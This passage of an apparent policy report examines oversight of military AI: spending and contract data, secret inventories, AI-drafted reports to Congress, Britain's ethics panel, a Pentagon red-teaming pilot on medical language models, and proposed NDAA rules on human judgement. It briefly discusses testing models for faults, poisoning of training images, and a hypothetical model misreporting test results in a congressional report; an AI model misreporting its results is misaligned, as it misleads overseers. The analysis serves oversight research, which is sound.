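| Palantir's agreement with the Army | Up to $10 billion | It is a limit on spending over ten years |
| Air Force autonomous aircraft | About $9 billion by 2029 | It is a forecast that includes the aircraft |
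| Cloud computing | Up to $9 billion | Much of the computing may have nothing to do with AI |

The $75 billion is therefore a rough guide to the size of the programmes, and the department may have spent less than that on AI. The figure could also be too low, because defence organisations with intelligence missions can keep their AI spending secret. The department's own budget categories are no more precise. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, which covered remotely piloted drones but left out AI that predicts repairs.

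Toh and Ayoub's contract data are more reliable. In the 2025 fiscal year, Palantir received $903 million in defence revenue and the drone maker Anduril $912 million. From 2016 to 2025, Palantir's defence revenue typically grew by 54% a year and Anduril's by 143%. These figures can help assess whether the Pentagon depends too heavily on a few suppliers, but not whether the products work.

Toh and Ayoub report that the US military's AI inventories are secret, and that Congress and the public often can't find out which types of system the Pentagon is adopting, how safe and effective they are, or how far their use complies with the laws of war. They also doubt that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor its suppliers' products.

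One gap concerns the senior review of autonomous weapons. In 2019, the department disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the review. In 2023, it declined to say whether that was still true, saying it could not comment on individual weapons, although a total would not identify any of them. Zero could mean that the department had no autonomous weapons, or that its exemptions covered all of them, and only the second should worry an overseer. Since 2025, the department has had to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, describing the weapon and giving the reason, so at least some legislators can now tell which explanation is correct.

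### Journalists and leaks

Much of what the public knows about military AI in combat comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. Journalists have reported how officers used Lavender, what may have gone wrong before the strike on the school in Minab, and how much worse Maven was at recognising tanks in snow. They were also the first to link Anthropic's Claude model to the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. Toh and Ayoub write that the department used Claude again the next month to analyse intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

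Senior officials had said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify high-priority targets in Iran. But in June, Michael said that the Pentagon's target lists "are developed independently of AI", and that AI could help decide when to strike a target that someone else had chosen.

Both accounts could be true if Michael meant the final, approved list and the others meant the suggestions that went into it. It matters whether a system suggests targets or only schedules strikes, because only the first kind can put a school on the list. An inventory that stated whether each system suggests targets would settle the question without revealing any target.

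Leaks are also an unreliable form of disclosure. Sources choose what to reveal, and journalists may not have access to the records that would show whether an example is typical. The figures for Maven's accuracy in snow, for example, came without the number of images or the version of the software. Reporters are more likely to hear about a disaster than about a detector that misses one vehicle in three.

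### Britain and other countries

Britain publishes a lot about its procedures but little about its AI systems. The table compares the Ministry of Defence's main public documents (JSP 936 and the October 2025 report on its Responsible AI officers) with the American records.

| Question | US civilian agencies | US Defense Department | UK Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | An entry for most use cases | A total, through GAO | No total in the 2025 report |
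| What data? | A short description | No public entries | Teams must record its origin internally |
| Which algorithm? | General type and any supplier | Some suppliers, through contracts | Little on individual systems |
| What do humans do? | Whether operators have training | Published rules for autonomous weapons | Published levels of approval |
| What did tests show? | Only whether they took place | User counts and occasional claims | No results in the 2025 report |
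| What is exempt? | National security systems, most basic research | The whole department | Low-risk office tools, from JSP 936 |
| How often do officials update it? | Every year | No regular public inventory | Annual internal statements |

The British public can therefore look up who should have approved a high-risk system, but these documents don't show whether the ministry has any. In the United States, the public knows roughly how many AI use cases the Pentagon has counted, but not what most of them are.

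Ukraine has disclosed more about data, including the kinds of battlefield images it collects. Israel acknowledges Lavender but insists that humans approve every strike. Each country has tended to release what serves its aims. Ukraine wants foreign companies to build on its data, and Israel wants to rebut the claim that a machine chose its targets.

Britain, the Netherlands and Canada also have public registers of algorithms or AI used across their governments. The template for the British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, includes a field for a model's performance, which the American form lacks. Anyone can search these registers for entries from the defence ministry. The kinds of system listed matter as well as the number, because ten entries on recruitment and maintenance would not help a reader who wanted to know about targeting.

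### Reports to Congress that AI helped to write

Legislators can order the Pentagon to report to them, so they do not depend on public inventories. But officials now use AI to help write some of these reports. In a June 2026 conversation published in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Michael described loading "all the papers" into GenAI.mil and having it draft an annual report to Congress. Michael said this took five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time.

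Another official, Jacob Glassman, told a similar story earlier in the year. He said he asked a short-staffed team to generate a report to Congress with GenAI.mil, and a week later the team called it "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not name the report, and the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Readers therefore can't compare the report with earlier ones.

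The Pentagon has good reason to want help with its reports to Congress. Rogelberg cites GAO data showing that Congress required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. If each report took 200 hours, 1,400 would keep about 140 people busy for a year. At five hours each, four people could do it. Many of these reports may be routine, and staff could spend the time saved on testing or monitoring.

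But five hours leaves little time for checking. An official who spent three minutes on each factual statement in a report would need all five hours to check 100 of them. Suppose the army is reporting on the vehicle detector, which had to pass tests in eight conditions and passed in seven. A language model given the test plan and the results might still write that the detector "was tested in all eight conditions and met its requirements". The sentence sounds right, and a committee that has only the report would have no way to notice the mistake.

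The slow method can also reveal missing evidence. An official who spends weeks collecting evidence may discover that nobody has monitored the detector since March, while a model that receives only the existing documents may not mention that any are missing.

When the interviewer raised the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, Michael replied that "there's risks in everything". He pointed to written policies and an hour-long training course that 50,000 people had signed up for, and compared AI to a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison works for staff who look up something they shouldn't, but less well for hallucinations, because a browser shows where a page came from, while a model can combine several documents into one sentence that none of them supports.

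AI drafting could make these reports easier to check if the Pentagon linked every figure to its source document, named the official who checked it and said which parts AI had drafted. Committee staff could then look up 20 figures at random, which is difficult with most reports written without AI. Without those links, Congress gets its reports faster but has less reason to trust them.

Even the rules for civilian agencies would reveal little about the use of AI to draft documents. OMB counts "generating first drafts of documents" as a common use, which an agency can report in a single line. An agency could make the same entry whether it used AI to draft a birthday message or a safety report for Congress.

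### Checking a claim about performance

Readers can use the public record to check whether a policy exists, who holds a contract and sometimes how many people use a system. Claims about how well a system works are much harder to check. The table lists some of the most specific performance claims.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts a 200-hour report to five hours | A Pentagon official | The report, the time spent on corrections and the number of errors |
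| Maven recognised tanks 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow | Press reports | Software version, number of images, false alerts |
| AI helps identify about 70% of enemy targets | Ukraine's defence ministry | How the ministry knows about the targets that AI missed |
| A majority of soldiers reported a physical impairment after using the Army's headset | A member of Congress | Number of soldiers, how long they wore it, how serious the effects were |

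None of these claims comes with enough information for an outsider to repeat the calculation. The figure from Ukraine is especially hard to interpret because, to know that AI identified 70% of targets, the ministry has to know how many there were, including those that nobody found at the time. It may have used a set of images that experts had already labelled, in which case the figure describes how the AI performed in a test rather than in combat.

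The claim about the headset is more convincing than the others because it went against the programme's interests and because a separate audit had already found problems with the testing. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2022 that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset in the field. Full disclosure would not have solved this problem, because the Army had no agreed standard for judging the results.

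## How can civil society take part in oversight?

Universities, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other parts of civil society can learn more about military AI than the armed forces publish. Some work with an armed force, and others investigate it without its help. The table compares four ways of taking part by what outsiders may see, do and publish.

| | What they see | What they do | What they may publish |
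|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Draft policies and briefings | Comment on them | General views, plus whatever the ministry releases |
| Testing | A system's answers, sometimes more | Look for faults | Whatever the contract allows |
| Joint research | What the participants choose to share | Write guidance or develop methods | Usually the finished work |
| Investigation | Public records, leaks, evidence from strike sites | Choose their own questions | Anything the law allows |

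Outsiders usually have to accept some limits on what they can publish in exchange for access. An adviser, for example, may read a policy months before the public does but be unable to discuss it. An investigator who has not accepted such limits can publish everything they find, but may never see a test result.

### Advice: the British ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to comment on the ministry's ethical principles for AI and how it applies them. Members join by invitation. Eight outside members attended the tenth meeting, in February 2025, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Four were academics. The others were an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, the head of an analytics firm, an official from the Pentagon's AI office attending in a personal capacity, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, the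 campaign group that pointed out that states need not share their weapons reviews. Ten people from the ministry and its agencies also attended.

The panel has no power to make decisions. Under the Ministry of Defence's terms of reference (2020), members get their papers at least 48 hours before a meeting and give about two hours each quarter. They may talk publicly about military AI in general, but may not share the papers or reveal discussions that the ministry has not made public. They must declare conflicts of interest, and the ministry's top civil servant decides whether a conflict rules someone out.

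Officials planned for the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel to eventually meet quarterly, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for its first meeting. At that rate, it would have met about 20 times by December 2025, but it had met only 11 times. The two meetings in 2025 were scheduled to last three and a half hours in total. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor on the panel, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that members "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023).

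The MOD calls the panel "instrumental" in developing its ethical principles. This is plausible because officials brought draft principles to both of the panel's meetings in March 2021, more than a year before publishing the final version. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, which is generally critical of the ministry, read the notes of the first discussion and found the members' comments constructive.

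The panel's later influence is harder to trace. In September 2023, a government data-ethics centre told members about its workshops with three AI project teams working on surveillance, command and control, and predicting where personnel would be redeployed. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that members warned that risk management must continue when a system passes from its developers to an operational unit. JSP 936 now requires the receiving organisation's officer to accept those risks. The panel may have prompted this rule, or officials may have already planned it. Outsiders could tell if the ministry published each recommendation and what it changed in response.

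Members also seem to work mostly from summaries. At the September 2023 meeting, they heard what the three teams had said about their own work, and the minutes record no examination of the systems themselves. In February 2025, an official planned to use the next meeting to present an analysis of the annual assurance statements from the ministry's organisations. The minutes of that meeting, held in December, include no such analysis, although the ministry had published its own summary of the statements in October. The panel could have asked to see the evidence behind the ministry's conclusion that its organisations manage ethical risks appropriately.

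The clearest change is that the panel itself has become more open. Members asked repeatedly for more transparency, but the ministry would not publish the minutes. In August 2023, Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) published papers from the first five meetings, which the group had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The next month, the ministry agreed to publish future minutes, and it has since released those of the first meeting. The Lords committee had also been pressing for more openness, so it is hard to tell whether members, campaigners or Parliament influenced the ministry most.

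### Would more power help?

Even a panel without power can make a ministry look accountable. The Lords committee told the government to engage with the public on autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence replied in *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that the panel was one way it learns about different perspectives, and that defence officials do not usually consult or poll the general public. Critics said the government was failing to engage with alternative ethical views, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

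Taddeo told the Lords that the panel was a step in the right direction but that other bodies should have "a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations". In January 2024 the panel discussed her proposal for an ethics board with more power to make decisions, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). The board could set how fully a project must meet each ethical requirement, depending on the project's risk. Officials said they were considering what they could learn from the idea, but the panel has remained advisory.

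A veto would have drawbacks. Members would need security clearances, detailed evidence on individual systems and far more time. Reviewing 20 projects a year for two hours each would take 40 hours, over ten times as long as the panel's scheduled meetings in 2025. Unelected academics could also block a weapon that ministers and Parliament wanted.

A duty to respond would be easier to introduce. The panel would make written recommendations, and the ministry would have to accept each one or explain publicly why it had not. Ministers would keep the final decision, but they could no longer ignore advice unnoticed.

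Giving outsiders more power would not always lead to more caution. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for December, members wanted the updated AI policy to focus on the ethical risks of *not* using AI, while remaining aware of problems such as automation bias. They also wanted operators to have ways to disagree with a machine, and suggested that future doctrine could cover how to trace the many small decisions that different AI systems have influenced. Such tracing would help auditors, because several programs may filter, rank and summarise intelligence before a target reaches a commander. Members also asked to meet more often, and the ministry promised a plan for regular meetings.

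### Does confidentiality silence critics?

The minutes usually list members' comments without names. Readers cannot tell whether Moyes objected to a policy or everyone supported it, so they could wrongly assume that Article 36 approved. Letting members publish a short dissent would fix this without revealing anything secret.

Taddeo's evidence to the Lords shows that a member can publicly criticise the panel's powers, secrecy and workload. It does less to show that a member could warn the public about a dangerous project, because the panel's terms forbid members to reveal undisclosed discussions. A security clearance would give critics better information, but they could face criminal penalties for revealing it. They might even avoid repeating what they had read in a newspaper, in case officials suspected them of leaking it.

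Armed forces and NGOs can reduce this problem by dividing the work. A few people with clearances can advise on secret systems while others, preferably from different organisations, stay outside and publish freely. This works only if armed forces do not use their conversations with the cleared group as a reason to ignore everyone else.

### Testing: language models for military medicine

Outsiders had more direct contact with AI in a Pentagon red-teaming exercise on military medicine. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail so that its owners can learn from the failures. The technology non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise for the CDAO, which announced the results in January 2025, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

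More than 200 people took part in the pilot, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. The volunteers tried three well-known language models at summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, using fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. They produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

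The arrangement is a good answer to the objection that civil society lacks military expertise, because neither group needed to know everything. Humane Intelligence knew how to organise the tests, and the clinicians could spot a summary that left out a dangerous drug interaction. But the participants named in the announcement were staff, and a patient might have noticed different problems, such as advice that only works if a soldier can easily see a specialist.

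The total of 800 findings is a poor measure of how safe the models are. It averages about four per participant, but the department did not say how many conversations they had. The rate would be one finding for every two conversations if they had 1,600, but only one for every hundred if they had 80,000. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and findings could range in severity from an awkward phrase to a lethal dose.

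Measuring bias takes a more controlled test. Suppose testers write 500 fictional cases in two versions that differ only in the patient's sex, and a model gives different medical advice in 60 of the pairs. Some of these differences may be due to chance, so the testers should also run 500 pairs of identical cases. If the advice differs in 45 of those, the patient's sex explains only about 15 of the 60 differences, or 3% of all pairs. The testers also need to record the direction of each difference, since consistently recommending weaker treatment for women is much more worrying than differences that go both ways.

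The department did not reveal which models it had tested. A spokesperson said it had hidden their identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. Hiding the names during a test is good practice, because a clinician who dislikes a company might judge its model more harshly. But preventing bias is a poor reason to withhold the names afterwards, when a hospital choosing between the models would want to know which one did worst.

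The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing future products, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department to run similar exercises. It had already offered a financial bounty in a red-teaming exercise in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The benchmarks could be the most useful result, because the department could run the same cases on every new model. But it would need to keep some cases secret, or suppliers could train their models to pass.

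The department also promised to follow the required risk-management practices if it fielded these medical tools and they counted as "covered AI" under a White House memo on national security. Trump has since rescinded that memo, so patients can no longer rely on the promise. A commitment to fix or explain serious findings, written into Humane Intelligence's contract, would not have depended on who was president.

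### Joint research: AutoPractices

In joint research, outsiders help write the guidance. A team at the University of Southern Denmark, working with SIPRI, produced the toolkit that The AutoPractices Project published in January 2026. The European Research Council, a public funder of science, paid for it, so the team did not need a defence ministry's money or permission to publish.

The 49 specialists took part in surveys, interviews and workshops in a personal capacity, and reviewed drafts. The team wanted to protect "human agency", which it defined as the ability to understand what a system will do, decide on an action in time and influence how the system is used. Each recommended practice supports at least one of these abilities. For example, keeping a log helps people understand a system, while being able to override it lets them act.

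The toolkit has 54 sets of practices covering a system's whole life. Eleven apply before development begins, such as deciding where not to use AI, and another ten apply during development and procurement. These 21 come before formal testing, when outsiders may not know that the system exists. This is a good argument for involving civil society early, because an NGO that first hears about a targeting system after its first strike can no longer influence many of the choices that shaped it.

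To strengthen audits, testers should also use independent audits continuously and not rely too heavily on suppliers' claims. Units should record information while a system is in use, as "black boxes" do on civilian aircraft. A panel of military, legal, technical and other experts should then use these records to decide whether to keep, pause or retire the system.

The toolkit leaves implementation to governments, developers and armed forces. The team suggests that they start by listing their resources and comparing their current practices with the toolkit, but doesn't report that any armed force has adopted it. Even if one had, it would be hard to tell whether the toolkit had caused a change, because many of the practices are already common for other military systems. The argument for human agency assumes that decision-makers act in good faith. The toolkit offers little protection against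 a commander who wants to avoid checks, though it can help a careful one who doesn't know what to check.

### Governments that convene outsiders

The Dutch government created a more official forum, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in 2023. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, runs its secretariat at the Dutch foreign ministry's request. HCSS (2026) reports that five commissioners presented the commission's recommendations at an international summit in Spain in February 2026, and that more than 40 states signed an outcome document that referred to the commission's report.

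This is more political recognition than most research receives, but a reference in a summit document doesn't require any state to change how it tests or uses AI. The evidence would be stronger if a government adopted a particular recommendation and could show what it now does differently.

The think tank also held a workshop on the RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform. When retraining the vehicle detector, an army might make its engineers responsible and the programme manager accountable, consult lawyers and testers, and inform the analysts before they use the new version. Filling in the matrix can reveal tasks that nobody has been assigned. It also makes an outsider's role explicit, which matters because a university that the army must consult before fielding a system has much more influence than one it only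 informs.

In Germany, the aircraft maker Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum in 2019 on the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). Germany, France and Spain had set out to develop this system, a combat aircraft with accompanying drones, together. The forum brought outside experts into the discussion while engineers could still change the design. But Airbus was helping to develop the system, so it had an interest in the outcome. Outsiders invited to such a forum should ask who chooses the participants and whether they can publish criticism that the company dislikes.

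### Does funding create dependence?

David Whetham, a professor of military ethics at King's College London, sits on the British panel. In 2024 his team and a partner, Compass Ethics, won a competitive Ministry of Defence contract to build an AI ethics training tool, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). They designed a set of playing cards with questions to help developers discuss ethical problems in practice. Whetham presented the work to the panel, and members agreed that using the cards should not become a box-ticking exercise.

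The cards could be useful, and the minutes contain no sign that the contract affected anyone's advice. But the arrangement put the members in an awkward position, because one was advising a customer and the others were assessing a colleague's product. At least four of the eight outside members at the February 2025 meeting had a professional or financial link to a defence organisation or arms company. They included Taddeo, who holds a fellowship linked to the ministry's research laboratory and has done research that it commissioned.

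Taddeo is nevertheless among the panel's most prominent critics, so such links don't always silence people. Self-censorship is the harder problem, since nobody else will know if a member withholds an objection because a contract is up for renewal.

Refusing all military money would limit participation to people with a salary from elsewhere, and universities usually have more of them than small NGOs do. The best solution is probably for a research council or parliament to fund the work, as the European Research Council did with AutoPractices. If the ministry has to pay, it should publish the amounts, and members should leave the room when the panel discusses their own contracts.

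### Investigation without permission

Investigators can avoid these conflicts by working without asking the armed forces for anything. Airwars, a London-based non-profit, collects local reports, photographs and other public evidence of civilian deaths. It estimates that the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria killed more than 8,000 civilians, while the coalition has acknowledged about 1,400. The two totals rest on different evidence. Airwars can use testimony from residents whom the coalition never interviewed, but it has no access to the targeting records that would confirm which aircraft struck which building.

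An outside investigator can show that a strike hit a school, but usually cannot show whether AI software suggested the target. The evidence is still valuable, because an army that doesn't know it hit a school will not look for the fault that caused the strike.

Investigators can also study documents. Drone Wars UK's freedom-of-information request produced the panel's terms of reference and notes from five meetings. The group's main complaint was that the ministry still had no framework for implementing its ethical principles 30 months after the panel first met. This was fair, since the ministry did not publish JSP 936 until November 2024. The group also argued that senior officials were losing interest, because they had begun to delegate chairing the panel. The later record is mixed. The ministry's second most senior civil servant chaired at least four of the next five meetings, but the chief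 scientific adviser stood in at the December 2025 meeting, when the ministry had not yet confirmed a future chair.

Officials had removed from these documents details of the draft framework and much of the panel's feedback on it, so Drone Wars UK could show that the work was late but could not judge its quality.

Human rights groups can also bring knowledge of AI from outside the military. Human Rights Watch has studied AI in public services, policing, migration and employment as well as in war. Someone who has seen a welfare office wrongly flag families because of outdated addresses knows what to ask about a military system that uses changes of address to score people. The group used its work on Israel's digital tools in Gaza to prepare recommendations for talks among states, companies and others in Geneva in June 2026.

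Investigation can also lead to cooperation. In 2019 Dutch journalists revealed that a 2015 Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, had killed about 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry then held a series of talks on civilian harm with NGOs and researchers, including Airwars, the peace organisation PAX and academics at Utrecht University. In 2022 it announced changes to how it would prevent and report such harm. The case suggests that a ministry may be more willing to listen after outsiders have shown what it missed, although the strike was not an AI case. Dutch universities also study the ethics and law of military AI with the country's defence academy, which gives researchers contact with officers before anything goes wrong.

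### Terms for a partnership

An NGO or university that wants to work with an armed force should settle the terms before it agrees to be named as a partner. The table lists terms that would address the problems in these cases.

| Subject | Possible term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Members see test plans, raw results and incident reports for the systems they discuss | The British panel seems to have relied mostly on summaries |
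| Meetings | Outside members can call a meeting and add to its agenda | The panel went almost ten months without meeting in 2025 |
| Publication | Members may publish findings and dissents after a 30-day security check | Minutes rarely show who disagreed |
| Response | Within 60 days, the ministry accepts each recommendation or explains its refusal publicly | Outsiders cannot tell what the panel changed |
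| Money | The ministry publishes payments, and members leave discussions of their own contracts | A panel member's team won a ministry contract |
| Follow-up | Someone outside the project repeats failed tests after a fix | The Pentagon announced 800 findings but not how many it had fixed |

The right to publish is probably the most important of these, because members can use it to expose failures to honour the others, such as when the ministry ignores a recommendation or withholds a test result. But an army could use the security check to delay a report indefinitely or remove whatever embarrasses it. The agreement should therefore let officials remove only details whose release would cause a specific harm, such as revealing how to fool a detector. A reviewer with security clearance from outside the chain of command could settle disputes, and members could publish if officials missed the deadline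 for the check.

If outsiders test a model through a controlled interface, the agreement should also let them choose their own questions.

Follow-up tests need new photographs, and enough of them to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Suppose a university finds that the vehicle detector wrongly flags 12 of 200 tractors, or 6%. After the developers retrain it, the university tests it on 200 new photographs, because the developers may have trained it on the old ones. This time it wrongly flags five, or 2.5%. With so few photographs, the difference could easily be chance. If the university used 1,000 photographs each time and false flags fell from 60 to 25, the evidence of improvement would be strong.

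Civil society groups also have obligations under these terms. A group that sends the ministry 200 minor recommendations could use up the time of the few people who understand the systems, so the agreement might limit each group to ten a year and require evidence for each recommendation. Groups should also publish their funding and methods, and correct their mistakes as openly as they expect the army to.

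An armed force may refuse most of these terms and offer only confidential briefings. An NGO might still accept if it could learn something that would prevent harm, and if the ministry did not present the NGO's attendance as approval. The NGO should keep enough staff and money outside the arrangement to go on investigating, so that it remains free to leave.

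## Who can make an armed force submit to oversight?

An armed force can reject every term an NGO proposes and carry on as before. It can't so easily ignore a legislature that funds its software, a judge who orders it to produce a document, or a company that may refuse to sell to it. The table shows what each source of pressure can do when an armed force is unwilling to submit to oversight.

| Source of pressure | What it can demand | What it can do about a refusal |
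|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Reports, testimony, classified briefings | Withhold money or change the law |
| National audit office | Records and interviews | Publicise the refusal and, in some countries, sue |
| Other states | Promises and exchanges of information | Withhold cooperation |
| Court | Evidence in a case, documents under information law | Order disclosure, unless a secrecy exemption applies |
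| Supplier | Limits on use in the contract | Decline to sell |

### Money and records

A legislature can order a report by a fixed date, but the army has little reason to meet the deadline unless something else depends on it. In the US defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats. A committee could likewise hold back 25% of the vehicle detector's funding until the army hands over the error rates for forest. The army would believe this threat because the sum is small, whereas it knows that few legislators would cut off all targeting software in the middle of a war.

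Legislators also choose when to use this power. The negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 authorises $1.141 trillion and leaves out $350 billion in one-time spending that the administration wanted, but it puts no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The negotiators made these choices after a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which Field describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

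Legislators' access to secrets varies between countries. Members of the US Congress can receive classified briefings. British select committees can formally send for papers, but in practice ministers decide which secret papers the committees see. Germany's constitution gives the opposition more power. The Bundestag's defence committee has the powers of a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of its members can force it to investigate a particular matter. A governing majority therefore can't block an inquiry into a targeting system just because the findings might embarrass the minister.

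National audit offices have stronger rights to records than most committees, but weaker powers to act on what they find. GAO can sue a department that withholds records, with some exceptions for intelligence. It can report that seven Responsible AI posts are empty but has no power to fill them. Britain's National Audit Office also has a legal right to government documents. It can examine whether the ministry got value for money from a detector, but the law forbids it to question the merits of the policy behind the purchase.

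### The Senate's rules for military AI

Congress can also write its own rules for military AI. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included some in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the rules' text came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

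The central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already used in Directive 3000.09 but never clearly defined. The committee tried to make it more specific by listing features that a system must have, several of which an overseer could check.

| Senate committee's requirement | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Keep records of the data and logic behind target selection | Find out whether software or a person first proposed a target |
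| Let operators intervene, shut the system down or take manual control | Test in trials whether they can do so in the seconds available |
| Give controllers adequate monitoring data | Check what the operator could see before a mistake |
| Have the Pentagon's operational test office examine systems against enemies who adapt | Compare the results with the supplier's own figures |
| Log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository | Look for the same fault in several units |
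| Never let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Apply a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what is "appropriate" |

The committee's text would also make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. A directive currently requires the review, and days before the committee finished its draft, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive. A statute would still apply after the rewrite, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it. Small Wars Journal reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, parts of which the committee adopted, would effectively override the president's order if it became law.

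The proposed rules could also cover software that does not fire weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the Pentagon had relied heavily on AI decision-support tools to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance around those too". Such governance would help with systems like Maven, which can influence thousands of strikes without meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon.

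But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The committee also gave more work to the operational test office, whose staff Hegseth had already halved and whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

The House took a lighter approach, which would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues when it revised its directive but leave most of the details to the department. The House Armed Services Committee's summary lists two relevant sections, one on deploying AI models rapidly and one on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from an advocacy group, criticised the House for failing to strengthen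 human control.

The House's version has some merit, because Congress amends statutes slowly and a technical rule that suits today's drones could be awkward for whatever replaces them in 2029. But the Pentagon would then define the standard for its own systems and could loosen it without a vote. Congress could avoid most of this problem by writing the duties into law, such as keeping target records, and letting the department set the file format.

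### What happened to the bill

The Senate committee reported its version on 16 June and the full House passed its own on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Negotiators from both chambers released a compromise text on 8 December. As of 9 December, it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the compromise is called, includes several sections on AI, autonomy and testing:

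- Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.
- Section 212 covers the deputy directors of the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports.
- Section 217 deals with a repository for test and evaluation, and with regional test hubs.
- Section 226 sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.
- Section 234 creates a pilot programme on automated tools for managing data security in AI systems.

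These sections are narrower than the Senate committee's June framework. A test repository could help an auditor compare results over time, but it isn't a repository of accidents and near misses. The data security pilot might make it harder to poison a model's training images, but it would do little about an analyst who accepts every alert. The Senate committee did not say in its announcement how the negotiators had settled the chambers' differences over human judgement in autonomous weapons, the part of the bill that matters most for oversight.

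The fiscal 2026 law already requires the Pentagon to report waivers for autonomous weapons. Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* highlights two other requirements, a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a steering committee to prepare the department for advanced AI. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead that committee, so it is another internal body. The AI provisions were numerous enough to fill their own subtitle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

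Senator Adam Schiff has also proposed the HALO Act, which would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons, require detailed records of how forces chose targets, and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Whistleblowers may help Congress more than another annual report would. Deeks worried that legislators can't tell which incidents involved AI, and an analyst who was present can tell them. A separate, bipartisan Senate bill focuses on suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October that it would have the defence secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance.

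### Notice within 72 hours

A legislature can't question a deployment it doesn't know about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a cleared legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The duty would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a human approving it at the time and might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

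The notice would confirm that the government had established who deployed the system and which commander was responsible, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects, but would not contain the underlying secrets. The committee could then publish a redacted summary.

Officials could easily write a reassuring notice about a review that barely took place. Malik and colleagues therefore want the committee to question the reviewers in closed session. It could ask a reviewer which records they read, what harm they considered and who approved the result. Several people would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to sign a false form. This is plausible, but Malik and colleagues call it a design inference and know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

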